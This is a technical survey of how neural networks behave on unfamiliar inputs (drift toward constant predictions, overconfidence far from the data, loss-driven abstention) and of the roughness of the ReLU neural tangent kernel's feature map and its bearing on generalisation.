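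Two assumptions remain. The low-rank result requires the global optimum of the minimum-norm problem, but the earlier work guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions. Kang and colleagues also hypothesize, but do not prove, that the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to miss the narrow direction.

They also add a single bias to the output and show that it is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training points with the smallest margin, which the network classifies least decisively. If 60 of these points have label +1 and 40 have label −1, the bias favours +1. The bias approximates the best constant guess only if these points have roughly the same class balance as the whole training set.

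### Where the drift fails

When Kang and colleagues created adversarial digits to mislead a classifier, the unfamiliarity score rose, but the predictions moved further from the best constant guess rather than closer to it. The features were also larger than those of genuine digits in every layer. This is consistent with the mechanism, because a search for misleading images probably finds images whose features align unusually well with the weights.

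Their other exception involved no adversary. The age predictor drifted towards the constant when they blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. It predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and the researchers suspect this was because it had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, a corruption that resembles a useful feature can strengthen the signal instead of weakening it.

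Even where the drift occurs, it may be too small to be useful, as Hein and colleagues' measurements on blurred noise images of ordinary brightness show. The last column gives the share of noise images that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of genuine test images pass.

| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Noise passing the threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
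| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 92.8 |

All four networks were less confident on noise, on average. But for CIFAR-10, average confidence fell only about 15% of the way to 0.1, the confidence of the best constant guess. Detection of individual noise images was also very poor, with most still passing as genuine.

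### A model that learns to abstain

The best constant guess depends on the loss, so a designer can choose a loss for which that guess is a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chosen class is correct with probability p, the expected reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is higher than the reward for abstaining only when p is above 80%.

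In one experiment, a network was trained with squared error to predict the reward of every action, and the action with the highest predicted reward was then taken. Naming the correct class earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network whose predictions drift towards these averages on unfamiliar images will therefore abstain, even though it was never trained on such images or told when to abstain.

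On CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, the reward network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. It received about as much reward as an ordinary classifier on familiar images, and its advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Its reward was also fairly close to that of an oracle, a classifier with the best abstention threshold and a temperature fitted to the unfamiliar images.

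The ordinary classifier almost never abstained, however, so the comparison with it was uneven. An ordinary classifier that abstains below 80% confidence would have been a fairer comparison, but the experiment did not include one. The results show that the choice of loss can turn the drift into cautious behaviour, but they do not show that predicting rewards works better than a simple confidence threshold. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available.

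### How caution and certainty fit together

These results and the theorem that confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray can both hold for the same network. The theorem fixes a direction and lets the length of the input grow without limit, whereas sketches, rotated digits and blurred faces mainly change the input's direction and leave its length much the same.

Suppose a two-class network uses two ReLU units to compute the logit difference z = 4⟨u, x⟩, where u is a fixed direction of length 1. If the training images lie near u and −u, the network's confidence on them is 98.2%. A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and a random direction in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to u, with a component along u that is typically 1/√3072, or 0.018. A random input of length 1 therefore has a z of about 0.07 and a confidence of 51.8%, close to the best constant guess of 50%. Making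 the input 55 times longer raises the confidence to 98.2%, the same as on the training images, and making it 96 times longer raises it to 99.9%.

A bias affects predictions for small inputs, but its effect becomes negligible far from the origin. If three quarters of the training images belonged to one class and the network had a bias of log 3, it would give random inputs of length 1 a probability of about 75% for that class, matching the class's share of the training images. Far from the origin, the network would still be nearly certain of the rarer class in half of all random directions.

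The same applies to the theorem of Kang and colleagues. Their networks have no biases, so f(tx) = t f(x), and a small output at length 1 means only that the output grows slowly as the input gets longer. The theorem doesn't show this growth because it allows no inputs longer than 1.

Trained image classifiers become certain at much smaller scaling factors than the example suggests. When Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images, a median factor of 8.1 was enough to make the CIFAR-10 classifier certain, and 1.5 was enough for digits. One likely reason is that pixel values are never negative, so noise images are far from perpendicular to photographs. An image of uniform noise, for example, makes an angle of only about 30° with a plain grey image.

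Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently. They restrict their claim of runaway growth to regression networks without normalisation, and give three reasons for the drift towards a constant: the softmax bounds the output, normalisation limits the activations, and distant inputs in high dimensions leave little more than the biases to determine the output. Only the third reason explains the drift, because the softmax also allows a probability of 1, and Kang and colleagues found the same weakening of features in networks without normalisation.

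A bounded output does not have to settle near the best constant guess either. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid (S-shaped) units on x² between −3 and 3, where the average label is 3. Its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. In a one-dimensional experiment with GELU units, the outputs of 14 out of 15 networks grew in both directions. The remaining network ended training with only positive input weights, so none of its hidden units responded far to the left, and its output returned to the final bias.

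### When real inputs grow: predicting Alzheimer's disease

Inputs run along a ray when some quantity has no natural upper limit. Ziomek and colleagues mention a robot whose camera is exposed to brighter light than any in its training data, and their experiments used unusually large proteins. Time is the clearest case, because every deployed model that takes a date as input will receive later and later dates.

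Hoffmann and Klein, for example, trained networks to distinguish three stages (normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's disease) from a summary of a brain scan and its date. The training data were 942 observations of 242 people from 2005 to 2008. The later tests used 92 observations from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 to 2025, all from people with at least one record in the early period.

Only the date grows here, while the scan summary stays in its usual range. To extend the certainty theorem to this case, Hoffmann and Klein treat the scan's contribution to the first layer as an extra bias, which leaves a ReLU network whose only input is the date. Whenever only one feature grows, the classes must also respond differently to that feature, a condition their statement omits. For example, if two stages have logits 2s + 0.1t and s + 0.1t, where s comes from the scan and t is the date, the gap between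 them is s at every date, so confidence does not grow.

The experiment compared a single network with a version that adapts its last layer to each patient's earlier records, each with and without averaging over uncertain last-layer weights. The table gives the expected calibration error (zero is perfect), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

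| Model | 2005–2008 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Single network, averaged weights | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Adapted to the patient | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Adapted to the patient, averaged weights | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Using the patient's history helped more than averaging over weights, and combining the two worked best. Averaging improved the predicted probabilities but hardly changed which stage the models chose.

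Hoffmann and Klein conclude that predictions reach their limiting form within a few years of the observed data. The clearest support comes from a simulation with synthetic scans and ten disease stages. The patients' records covered about 14 months, and the tests extended up to four and a half years beyond them. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%. In the trajectory they plotted, outside the observed period, the version without averaging put nearly all its probability on one stage. Its calibration error was 0.64, compared with 0.39 for the version with averaging.

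On the real data, the single network was overconfident but not nearly certain. For the 11 latest scans, fifteen years beyond its training data, its macro-F1 (an accuracy score that weights the three stages equally) was 5.56%, which is possible only if it classified exactly one scan correctly, an accuracy of 9%. The calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.55 means the average confidence was at most about 65%. The probabilities had therefore not reached the theorem's limit, and eleven scans are too few to say much about how quickly they approach it.

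### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated Kang and colleagues' experiments on the large models of 2025 and 2026, but several studies are relevant.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) tested models on a sine wave beyond the range of their examples. The error was 155.9% for a plain network and 226.2% for TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that takes a table of labelled examples as input and predicts new rows without further training. If these percentages are relative to the size of the wave, always predicting its average, zero, would give an error of about 100%, so neither model fell back on the best constant guess. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, had an error of 8.9%. Replacing the raw input with sines and cosines of it reduced TabPFN's error to 0.1%, because the input then moved around a circle instead of growing indefinitely. This method requires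 someone to know that the pattern repeats, so it doesn't suit patterns that don't, such as the course of a progressive disease.

Other work on TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, gives indirect evidence of caution. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of data while staying correct on known examples. They argue that the model is less sure of its predictions on unfamiliar data, so contradicting them should interfere less with the known examples. They measured this interference on ten datasets, and it was weaker for unfamiliar data on nine of them. Their theorem covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets.

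A language model's default may depend on a small part of its training data. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), answers to unfamiliar questions drift towards the answers in those fine-tuning examples (examples used for further training) that were unfamiliar to the pretrained model. If so, a developer could make the default more cautious by changing the answers in those examples, much as the choice of rewards led the image networks to abstain.

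Without such training, caution may not appear in the wording. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted phrases such as "not sure" in the output of small language models, including several versions of GPT-2. None used them significantly more often for questions outside its training data, and a model trained on classical Chinese used them less often, in 3.5% of answers compared with 8.3% for questions within its training data. Yet the largest GPT-2 gave much lower probabilities to invented history than to real history, so its internal probabilities did reflect the unfamiliarity.

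*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. But hedging only weakly distinguished wrong answers from correct ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

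## The neural tangent kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz

The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network grows far from the data, and it is also rough at very small distances. Bietti and Mairal proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, the distance between two inputs' feature vectors can be arbitrarily many times the distance between the inputs, if the inputs are close enough together. Functions that the kernel fits can therefore change steeply between two nearly identical inputs.

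### Two unit vectors at a small angle

Let x and y be unit vectors at an angle θ. Each has kernel value 2 with itself, so the squared distance between their feature vectors is

‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖² = K(x, x) + K(y, y) − 2K(x, y) = 4 − 2κ(cos θ),

where κ(cos θ) = 2cos θ (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π, as before. For small θ, cos θ is about 1 and sin θ is about θ, so κ is about 2 − θ/π. The squared feature distance is then about 2θ/π. The inputs themselves are about θ apart, which gives the ratio

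‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ ≈ √(2/(πθ)).

The ratio is about 8 at θ = 0.01, 80 at θ = 0.0001 and 800 at θ = 0.000001. No constant L can bound it, so the feature map is not Lipschitz. Bietti and Mairal obtain the same result by differentiating κ with respect to u = cos θ. The derivative contains the term 1/(π√(1 − u²)), which grows without limit as u approaches 1.

### The switches in the first-layer gradients

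The gradients that make up the features behave very differently in the two layers. The table gives the distance between the feature vectors of x and y for each layer, then the ratio for both layers together.

| Angle θ | Output-layer features | First-layer features | Ratio for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0989 | 0.271 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.00999 | 0.0804 | 8.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000100 | 0.00798 | 80 |

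The first-layer features are the only ones that break the Lipschitz property, since the output-layer features move about as far as the input does. In the earlier notation, the gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights is √(2/m)·vⱼx if the unit is on and zero if it is off. If the unit switches between x and y, this gradient jumps between zero and its full value, however close x and y are. A fraction θ/π of the units switch, and each adds 2vⱼ²/m to the squared distance. Since vⱼ² averages 1, they add 2θ/π in total.

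The same unit's output-layer feature is proportional to its activation. If the unit switches on or off between two close inputs, its activation is near zero at both, so this feature barely changes.

The feature map gets rougher with depth. In Bietti and Mairal's recursive formula for deeper networks, each additional layer multiplies the previous tangent kernel by a factor of about 1 − θ/π. For n hidden layers, the squared feature distance is about n(n + 1)θ/π. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises the ratio at θ = 0.01 from about 8 to about 59. Part of the increase comes from the larger norms of feature vectors in deeper networks, but the distance relative to the norm still grows like √n.

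### The bound that does hold

Bietti and Mairal also proved an upper bound for any two nonzero inputs:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖) + 2‖x − y‖.

For close inputs the square root dominates. On the unit sphere, the feature map is therefore Hölder-1/2. At θ = 0.01 the bound is 0.12 and the true distance is 0.081. (Their proof gives 1/2π as the smallest value of one of the ratios involved, where 2/π is correct, but the bound only uses the largest value, which is 1.)

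Away from the unit sphere, the distance between feature vectors also depends on the factor min(‖x‖, ‖y‖). Two inputs of length 1 that are 0.01 apart in direction have feature vectors 0.08 apart. If the inputs instead have length 100 and are 0.01 apart at right angles to the ray from the origin, their feature vectors are 0.80 apart. Far fewer units switch between the longer inputs, but each switch changes the gradient by a vector a hundred times as long.

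The exponent ½ is typical of kernels with a kink where their two arguments meet. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, writes the squared feature distance as

[K(x, x) − K(y, x)] + [K(y, y) − K(x, y)].

The squared feature distance is [K(x, x) − K(x, y)] + [K(y, y) − K(x, y)]. If K is Lipschitz in each argument with constant L, each bracket is at most L‖x − y‖, so the feature distance is at most √(2L‖x − y‖). A kernel can therefore be Lipschitz without having a Lipschitz feature map. If K is smooth enough at x = y, the first-order parts of the two brackets cancel. The squared distance is then proportional to ‖x − y‖², and the feature map is Lipschitz near that point. They do not cancel for the tangent kernel, because κ is approximately 2 − |θ|/π near θ = 0 and so decreases to first order in both directions.

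### What this means for functions of norm 1

As Fiedler notes, every function f in the RKHS is Lipschitz with respect to the feature distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖, with its norm ‖f‖ as the constant. This follows from the earlier inequality |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖. The roughness appears when we use the ordinary distance between inputs instead.

For any pair x and y, one function of norm 1 attains the inequality exactly:

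f = (Φ(x) − Φ(y)) / ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖.

Here Φ(x) is the function K(·, x). When the angle between x and y is 0.0001, this f changes by 0.008 between them, an average slope of 80. At an angle of 10⁻⁸, the slope is about 8,000, but the change is only 0.00008. The space therefore contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily steep slopes, but the Hölder-type bound keeps the steepest changes tiny. Over a distance of 0.0001, no function of norm 1 on the unit sphere can change by more than about 0.01.

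A kernel fit to finitely many training examples is always Lipschitz, because it is a finite sum of functions K(·, xᵢ), each with a bounded slope. But its norm alone does not bound its slope. The RKHS also contains limits of such sums that are not Lipschitz. If every function in the RKHS were Lipschitz, then by the uniform boundedness principle one Lipschitz constant would hold for all functions of norm 1, and no such constant exists.

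### Stretched and shifted images

Stretching or rotating a photograph slightly rarely changes what it shows, so an image classifier's features should not change much either. In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, Bietti and Mairal (2017) analysed this stability for kernels based on convolutional networks. Their guarantee also covers the kernel of a wide convolutional ReLU network in which only the last layer is trained. The distance between the features of an image and those of its deformed version is at most proportional to the local stretching, plus a term for the overall shift.

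For the tangent kernel, Bietti and Mairal could prove only a weaker guarantee. Suppose a deformation moves each point of the image by at most M and stretches the image locally by at most D, where D is no more than ½. An image enlarged by 1%, for example, has D = 0.01. For a network with n convolutional layers, the feature distance is at most

(C₁n^(7/4)√D + C₂n²D + C₃√(n + 1)·M/σ) · ‖x‖,

where σ is the scale of the last pooling layer (a layer that averages neighbouring positions). C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the image patches that each layer combines. For a pure shift, D is zero and only the last term remains, which coarser pooling reduces. For small deformations the √D term dominates. Making a deformation a hundred times smaller then reduces this term only tenfold, whereas it reduces a term proportional to D a hundredfold.

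The dependence on depth is also worse, with n² where the earlier guarantee has n, partly because the tangent kernel's feature vectors get longer as depth increases. According to Bietti and Mairal, using small patches improves stability more than using few layers.

An upper bound may be loose, so they also computed actual distances. They compared one handwritten 5 with sets of 20 deformed images, using the exact kernels of a network with two convolutional layers. The deformations varied in strength by a factor of 300. For weak deformations, distance from the original grew faster under the tangent kernel than under the last-layer kernel, as the theory predicts. Distances under the tangent kernel were generally larger, so their faster growth is better evidence of roughness than their size. The test used only one digit, and neither result measures how often a classifier would change its answer.

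### Training only the last layer

If the first-layer weights stay fixed, their on-off gradients no longer appear among the features. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, derived the exact Lipschitz constant of the remaining feature map. They consider features of the form σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where σ is the activation function, the entries of w are independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation γ, and b is a random bias. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value, over all inputs x, of

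√(E[ζ²σ′(ζ‖x‖ + b)²]),

where ζ is the component of w in the direction of x. This is the root-mean-square slope of the features along that direction.

For a ReLU, σ′ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the distribution of b is symmetric about zero, changing the signs of ζ and b switches off every unit that was on, without changing ζ². The units that are on therefore contribute exactly half of E[ζ²] = γ², so the constant is γ/√2 for every input. The standard bound for multilayer networks gives γ. The kernel here has an extra factor of 2, which multiplies feature distances by √2, so its constant is 1 when γ = 1. This agrees with the output-layer column in the table of angles, where the features never move further than the input.

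The formula doesn't apply to the first-layer part of the tangent kernel, because the features in that part are step functions. They are flat on either side of the point where the ReLU switches on, so their derivatives there don't capture the jump that makes the feature map non-Lipschitz.

Reverdi and colleagues also show when the feature map is Lipschitz for kernels that depend only on x − x'. They write such a kernel as an average over random cosine waves, and the feature map is Lipschitz exactly when the frequencies of these waves have a finite second moment. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ²‖x − x'‖²/2), the frequencies are normally distributed and the feature map's Lipschitz constant is γ. For the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖), the exponential kernel of the earlier example, the frequencies follow a Cauchy distribution, which has an infinite second moment, so the feature map is not Lipschitz.

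A kernel's feature map can fail to be Lipschitz even when the slopes of all its features share one upper bound. Fiedler states that a kernel produces only Lipschitz functions, with constants proportional to their norms, if it is a sum Σᵢ fᵢ(x)fᵢ(x') of functions whose Lipschitz constants share one upper bound. The kernel min(x, x') on the interval from 0 to 1, which Reverdi and colleagues use as an example, is a counterexample. It is such a sum, with sine waves of slope at most √2 as the fᵢ, but the squared distance between the features of x and y is x + y − 2min(x, y) = |x − y|, so its feature map is only Hölder-1/2. Fiedler's proof wrongly assumes that the root of a sum of squares is at least as large as the sum of absolute values.

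### Other activations

Leaky ReLU and SELU, an activation that follows an exponential curve below zero, have a kink at zero and share the ReLU's roughness. For networks with biases or at least two hidden layers, *Beyond ReLU* proves that the smoothness of the RKHS on the unit sphere depends on how smooth the activation is at zero, not on the depth. For the ReLU, the RKHS contains the same functions as that of the Laplace kernel, with norms that agree up to constant factors. Since the Laplace kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz on the sphere, the feature maps of these ReLU networks' tangent kernels aren't either.

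The common version of ELU equals exp(t) − 1 below zero and t above it. Its slope is continuous at zero, but its second derivative jumps there. The tangent kernel of an ELU network corresponds, in the same sense, to the Matérn kernel with parameter 3/2, which is smoother than the Laplace kernel. Reverdi and colleagues show that Matérn kernels are Lipschitz when this parameter exceeds 1, so the ELU network's kernel is Lipschitz on the sphere.

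Bietti and Mairal give an explicit constant for one hidden layer and a twice-differentiable activation σ. Write γ₀, γ₁ and γ₂ for the averages of σ(u)², σ′(u)² and σ″(u)² over a standard normal u. For unit vectors, and without the extra factor of 2 in the ReLU kernel, the feature map is Lipschitz with constant

√(max(γ₀ + γ₁, 2γ₁ + γ₂)).

For softplus, log(1 + exp(u)), a smoothed ReLU, the averages are about 0.92, 0.29 and 0.04, so the constant is 1.10. Bietti and Mairal report 1.75 because their three averages omit the factor 1/√(2π) in the normal density.

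A smooth activation guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant can be large. The function log(1 + exp(βu))/β approaches the ReLU as β grows, and γ₂ is then about 0.066β. With β = 10,000, the Lipschitz constant is about 26. The tangent kernel of such a network is almost as rough as the ReLU's at angles well above 1/β and becomes smooth only at smaller angles.

The restriction to unit vectors matters for the same reason. Multiplying an input by 10,000 changes the shape of an ordinary softplus in the same way as setting β to 10,000, so the features of very long input vectors also switch almost abruptly. The softplus kernel's feature map therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space.

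### Finite networks lie outside the function space

Bietti and Mairal point out that neither finite-width networks nor their linear approximations belong to the RKHS of the limiting kernel. These functions may therefore lack the smoothness that the Hölder-type bound guarantees within the RKHS.

The linear approximation isn't even continuous. If training changes a unit's incoming weights by δⱼ, the approximation gains the term √(2/m)·vⱼ⟨δⱼ, x⟩ at inputs x where the unit was on at the start of training, but not at inputs where it was off. The approximation therefore usually jumps at the boundary between these regions. In the lazy regime δⱼ is of order 1/√m, so each jump is of order 1/m and disappears only in the infinite-width limit.

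A finite ReLU network is continuous and consists of finitely many affine pieces, so it is Lipschitz, with a constant equal to its steepest slope. The creases between pieces keep it out of the kernel's RKHS. With three or more inputs, even a single unit max(0, ⟨w, x⟩) has infinite norm, which can be calculated from the kernel's eigenvalues. The result about the feature map therefore does not imply that any particular finite network has unlimited slope, and the Hölder-type bound does not limit the network's slope either.

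Width also determines the scale at which the square-root law appears in a finite network's gradients. On average, mθ/π units switch between two inputs, which is less than one when θ is below π/m, or about 0.0003 radians for 10,000 units. Between most pairs of inputs that close, no unit switches and the gradient changes smoothly, but it jumps between the few pairs where a unit does switch.

For networks that train only the last layer, Reverdi and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz constant of finitely many random features approaches the exact infinite-width value, but their simulations support this. They drew 3,000 random feature maps at each width, for one-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1, and estimated each map's constant from its slopes at 99 points. As the number of features grew, the 90th percentile of these estimates approached the theoretical value for ReLU features and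 for two kinds of cosine features. Testing 99 points can miss the steepest slope, and results for one-dimensional inputs are weak evidence about images.

### Roughness does not cause confidence far from the data

The tangent kernel's roughness and its linear growth might seem to be two signs of one instability. Bietti and Mairal's description of the RKHS separates them. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, every function in the space has the form

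f(x) = ‖x‖ · g(x/‖x‖),

where g belongs to the RKHS on the unit sphere and has the same norm as f. The function g depends only on direction, and any roughness in f comes from g. The factor ‖x‖ produces the growth, and it would do so for any g, however smooth.

Along a ray from the origin, g is constant. The features satisfy Φ(tx) = tΦ(x), so for a unit vector x the feature vectors of tx and sx are exactly √2·|t − s| apart. Scaling an input never switches a unit on or off in a network without biases, so the feature map's non-Lipschitz behavior appears only when the input changes direction.

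With biases, units do switch along a ray, but roughness and growth still make separate contributions. Appending a constant 1 to the input, as before, one finds that a small step h along a ray of unit direction changes the features by a squared distance of about

2h/π + 2h².

The term 2h/π comes from units switching on or off. It makes the feature map rough at every distance, because far fewer units switch further out but each has a larger gradient. The term 2h² comes from the stretching, and it is the larger term when h > 1/π and dominates when h is large. The last-layer kernel has no term proportional to h, but its predictions also grow linearly.

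The kernels in the table below cover all four combinations of roughness and behaviour far from the training data. In the table, r is the distance between two inputs, and in the rows for the two ReLU kernels both inputs are unit vectors. The last column gives each kernel's prediction at 10x₁ after fitting one training example, a unit vector x₁ with label 1.

| Kernel | Squared feature distance for small r | Lipschitz constant | Far from the data | Prediction at 10x₁ |
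|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer ReLU | r² | 1 | Grows linearly | 10 |
| Neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network | 2r/π | None | Grows linearly | 10 |
| Gaussian, exp(−r²/2) | r² | 1 | Fades to zero | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Laplace, exp(−r) | 2r | None | Fades to zero | 0.0001 |

The Laplace kernel and deep ReLU tangent kernels give the same set of functions on the unit sphere. Two kernels can therefore have equivalent roughness among inputs of length 1 but behave in opposite ways as those inputs grow.

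Layer normalisation allows the same comparison within a single architecture. In a very wide network with one hidden layer and no biases, it makes the kernel independent of the inputs' lengths, so predictions no longer grow along a ray from the origin. The kernel is unchanged for unit vectors, though, so two of them at an angle of 0.01 radians are still about eight times as far apart in feature space as in input space.

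Using a smoother kernel with the same growth can make predictions far from the data more extreme. Suppose the training data are two unit vectors 0.01 apart, with labels +1 and −1. The tangent kernel's feature vectors for them are 0.081 apart, so a function that fits both labels needs a norm of at least 2/0.081, or about 25. The smoother last-layer kernel's feature vectors are 0.01 apart, so the norm must be at least 200. This larger norm leads to larger predictions away from the data. At distance t from the origin, in the plane of the two examples and 60° beyond the positive one, the tangent kernel predicts 4.0t and the last-layer kernel predicts 116t.

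Close examples with opposite labels are an extreme case, but the same difference appears in the earlier example with label +1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1). The last-layer kernel predicts 0.467t straight down, and the tangent kernel predicts 0.189t. A network with only its last layer trained would have a Lipschitz feature map, yet it would reach any given confidence in that direction at less than half the distance that the tangent kernel would.

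## What the roughness means for generalisation

The first-layer gradients that make the tangent kernel's feature map non-Lipschitz also let the kernel fit finely varying functions that the smoother last-layer kernel can fit only with a very large norm. Whether this helps a trained network depends mostly on how noisy the labels are and when training stops.

### The price of fine detail

Bietti and Mairal compared the two kernels by breaking them down into spherical harmonics. On a circle, these are the waves cos(kφ) and sin(kφ), where φ is the angle and the degree k is the number of cycles in one turn. On the unit sphere in p dimensions, they are polynomials that play the same role, and a higher degree again means finer detail. For unit vectors x and y and a network without biases, each kernel can be written as

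K(x, y) = Σₖ μₖ Σⱼ Yₖⱼ(x)Yₖⱼ(y),

where the Yₖⱼ are the harmonics of degree k and the μₖ are the kernel's eigenvalues. A function with coefficients aₖⱼ has the squared norm Σ aₖⱼ²/μₖ, so detail of degree k is expensive when μₖ is small.

For large even k, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel fall like k^(−p), and those of the last-layer kernel like k^(−(p+2)). On the circle, where p = 2, one can integrate the formula for κ and get exact values for every even k from 2 upwards:

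- tangent kernel: μₖ = (2/π²)(k² + 3)/(k² − 1)²
- last-layer kernel: μₖ = (4/π²)/(k² − 1)²

The table gives the resulting norm of the single wave cos(kφ).

| Cycles k | Norm under the tangent kernel | Norm under the last-layer kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 15 | 110 |
| 100 | 157 | 11,106 |

For large k, doubling the number of cycles doubles the norm under the tangent kernel but quadruples it under the last-layer kernel.

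Bietti and Mairal used these rates to derive two results about even functions, which satisfy f(−x) = f(x). An even function belongs to the tangent kernel's RKHS if it has bounded derivatives up to order p/2 or higher. For the last-layer kernel, the condition requires one more derivative.

The second result concerns even functions that are only Lipschitz. If such a function has Lipschitz constant η and never exceeds η in size, some function of norm at most δ in the tangent kernel's RKHS approximates it everywhere to within

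C(p) · η · (δ/η)^(−1/(p/2 − 1)) · log(δ/η),

where C(p) depends only on the dimension. For the last-layer kernel the exponent is −1/(p/2). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the guaranteed error takes a norm 2^(p/2 − 1) times as large with the tangent kernel and 2^(p/2) times as large with the last-layer kernel. In four dimensions these factors are 2 and 4. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit they are 2^391 and 2^392, so neither guarantee is of practical use for arbitrary Lipschitz functions of images.

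### Counting derivatives

A Sobolev space groups functions by how many derivatives they have, and it allows fractions of a derivative. The space H^s on d-dimensional space contains the functions for which

‖f‖² = ∫ (1 + |ξ|²)^s |f̂(ξ)|² dξ

is finite, where f̂(ξ) is the strength of frequency ξ in f. When s is a whole number, this means that f and all its derivatives up to order s have finite squared integrals. On a bounded region, H^s consists of the restrictions of such functions.

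The eigenvalues determine which Sobolev space corresponds to the tangent kernel. A normalised harmonic of degree k has a squared norm of about k^p in the kernel's function space and about k^(2s) in the Sobolev space of order s, so s = p/2. The unit sphere in p dimensions has dimension d = p − 1, which gives s = (d + 1)/2. For the last-layer kernel, s = (d + 3)/2, which is one derivative more.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, confirm this value for ordinary inputs. They show that for ReLU networks with biases and at least two hidden layers, the tangent kernel's RKHS on the cube [0, 1]^d is the Sobolev space H^((d+1)/2), with norms that agree up to constant factors. The smoothness s = (d+1)/2 is therefore 1 for one input and 5 for nine.

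The Hölder exponent ½ follows from this value. With one input, s = 1 means that the slope f′ has a finite squared integral, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(y)| = |∫ f′| ≤ √|x − y| · √(∫ f′²).

In higher dimensions, by a standard theorem, functions in H^s are Hölder with exponent s − d/2 when that exponent is between 0 and 1. For the neural tangent kernel, s = (d + 1)/2, so the exponent is ½ in every dimension. Roughly, moving an input by a small distance h mainly affects the features with frequencies of about 1/h and above. Their total weight is proportional to h^(2s − d) = h, so the feature vector moves a distance proportional to √h. For the last-layer kernel, s − d/2 is 3/2, which is enough to guarantee a bounded first derivative and is consistent with that kernel's Lipschitz feature map.

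Statisticians usually list eigenvalues one by one instead of by degree. On an ordinary sphere (d = 2) there are 2k + 1 harmonics of degree k, so the first 100 harmonics cover degrees 0 to 9. In general, the number of harmonics up to degree k grows like k^d, and the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−(d+1)/d). Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* that this rate holds for ReLU networks of any fixed depth and for fairly general input regions and distributions. The rate is i^(−2) for one input variable and about i^(−1.11) for nine.

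### Stopping early on a line

Suppose that each training label is the true value f*(xᵢ) plus random noise of variance σ². The tangent kernel can fit the noise exactly, so it matters how far training gets. With squared error and a zero start, the kernel's prediction at training time τ is

f_τ(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−τK/n))y,

where n is the number of samples. If a component of the labels belongs to an eigenvalue λ of K/n, training has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λτ) of it by time τ. Smooth components have large eigenvalues, so training fits them first.

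In *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) bounded the error of wide networks with one input and one hidden layer. If f* lies in the tangent kernel's RKHS and training stops at a time proportional to n^(2/3), the average squared error is at most of order n^(−2/3). No method can achieve a better rate for all such functions.

A simplified calculation reproduces both exponents. If the eigenvalues are 1/j² for j = 1, 2, 3, … and n = 1,000, so that τ = 100, training has fitted 63% of the tenth component and 1% of the hundredth. The prediction therefore uses roughly the first ten components. Each adds noise of variance σ²/n, for a total of 0.01σ². If f* has norm R, the omitted components add an error of at most R²/10², or 0.01R². Both errors are of order 0.01, which is 1,000^(−2/3). Stopping earlier would increase the error from omitted components, and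 stopping later would increase the error from noise.

Lai and colleagues also showed that, with equally spaced inputs, a sufficiently wide network trained for longer than a multiple of n² log n almost exactly joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. Between two points, the noise in the prediction is a weighted average of the noise in their labels, and its variance averages ⅔σ² along the segment. More samples bring the points closer together but don't reduce this error. If the labels had no noise, the lines would converge to the true function.

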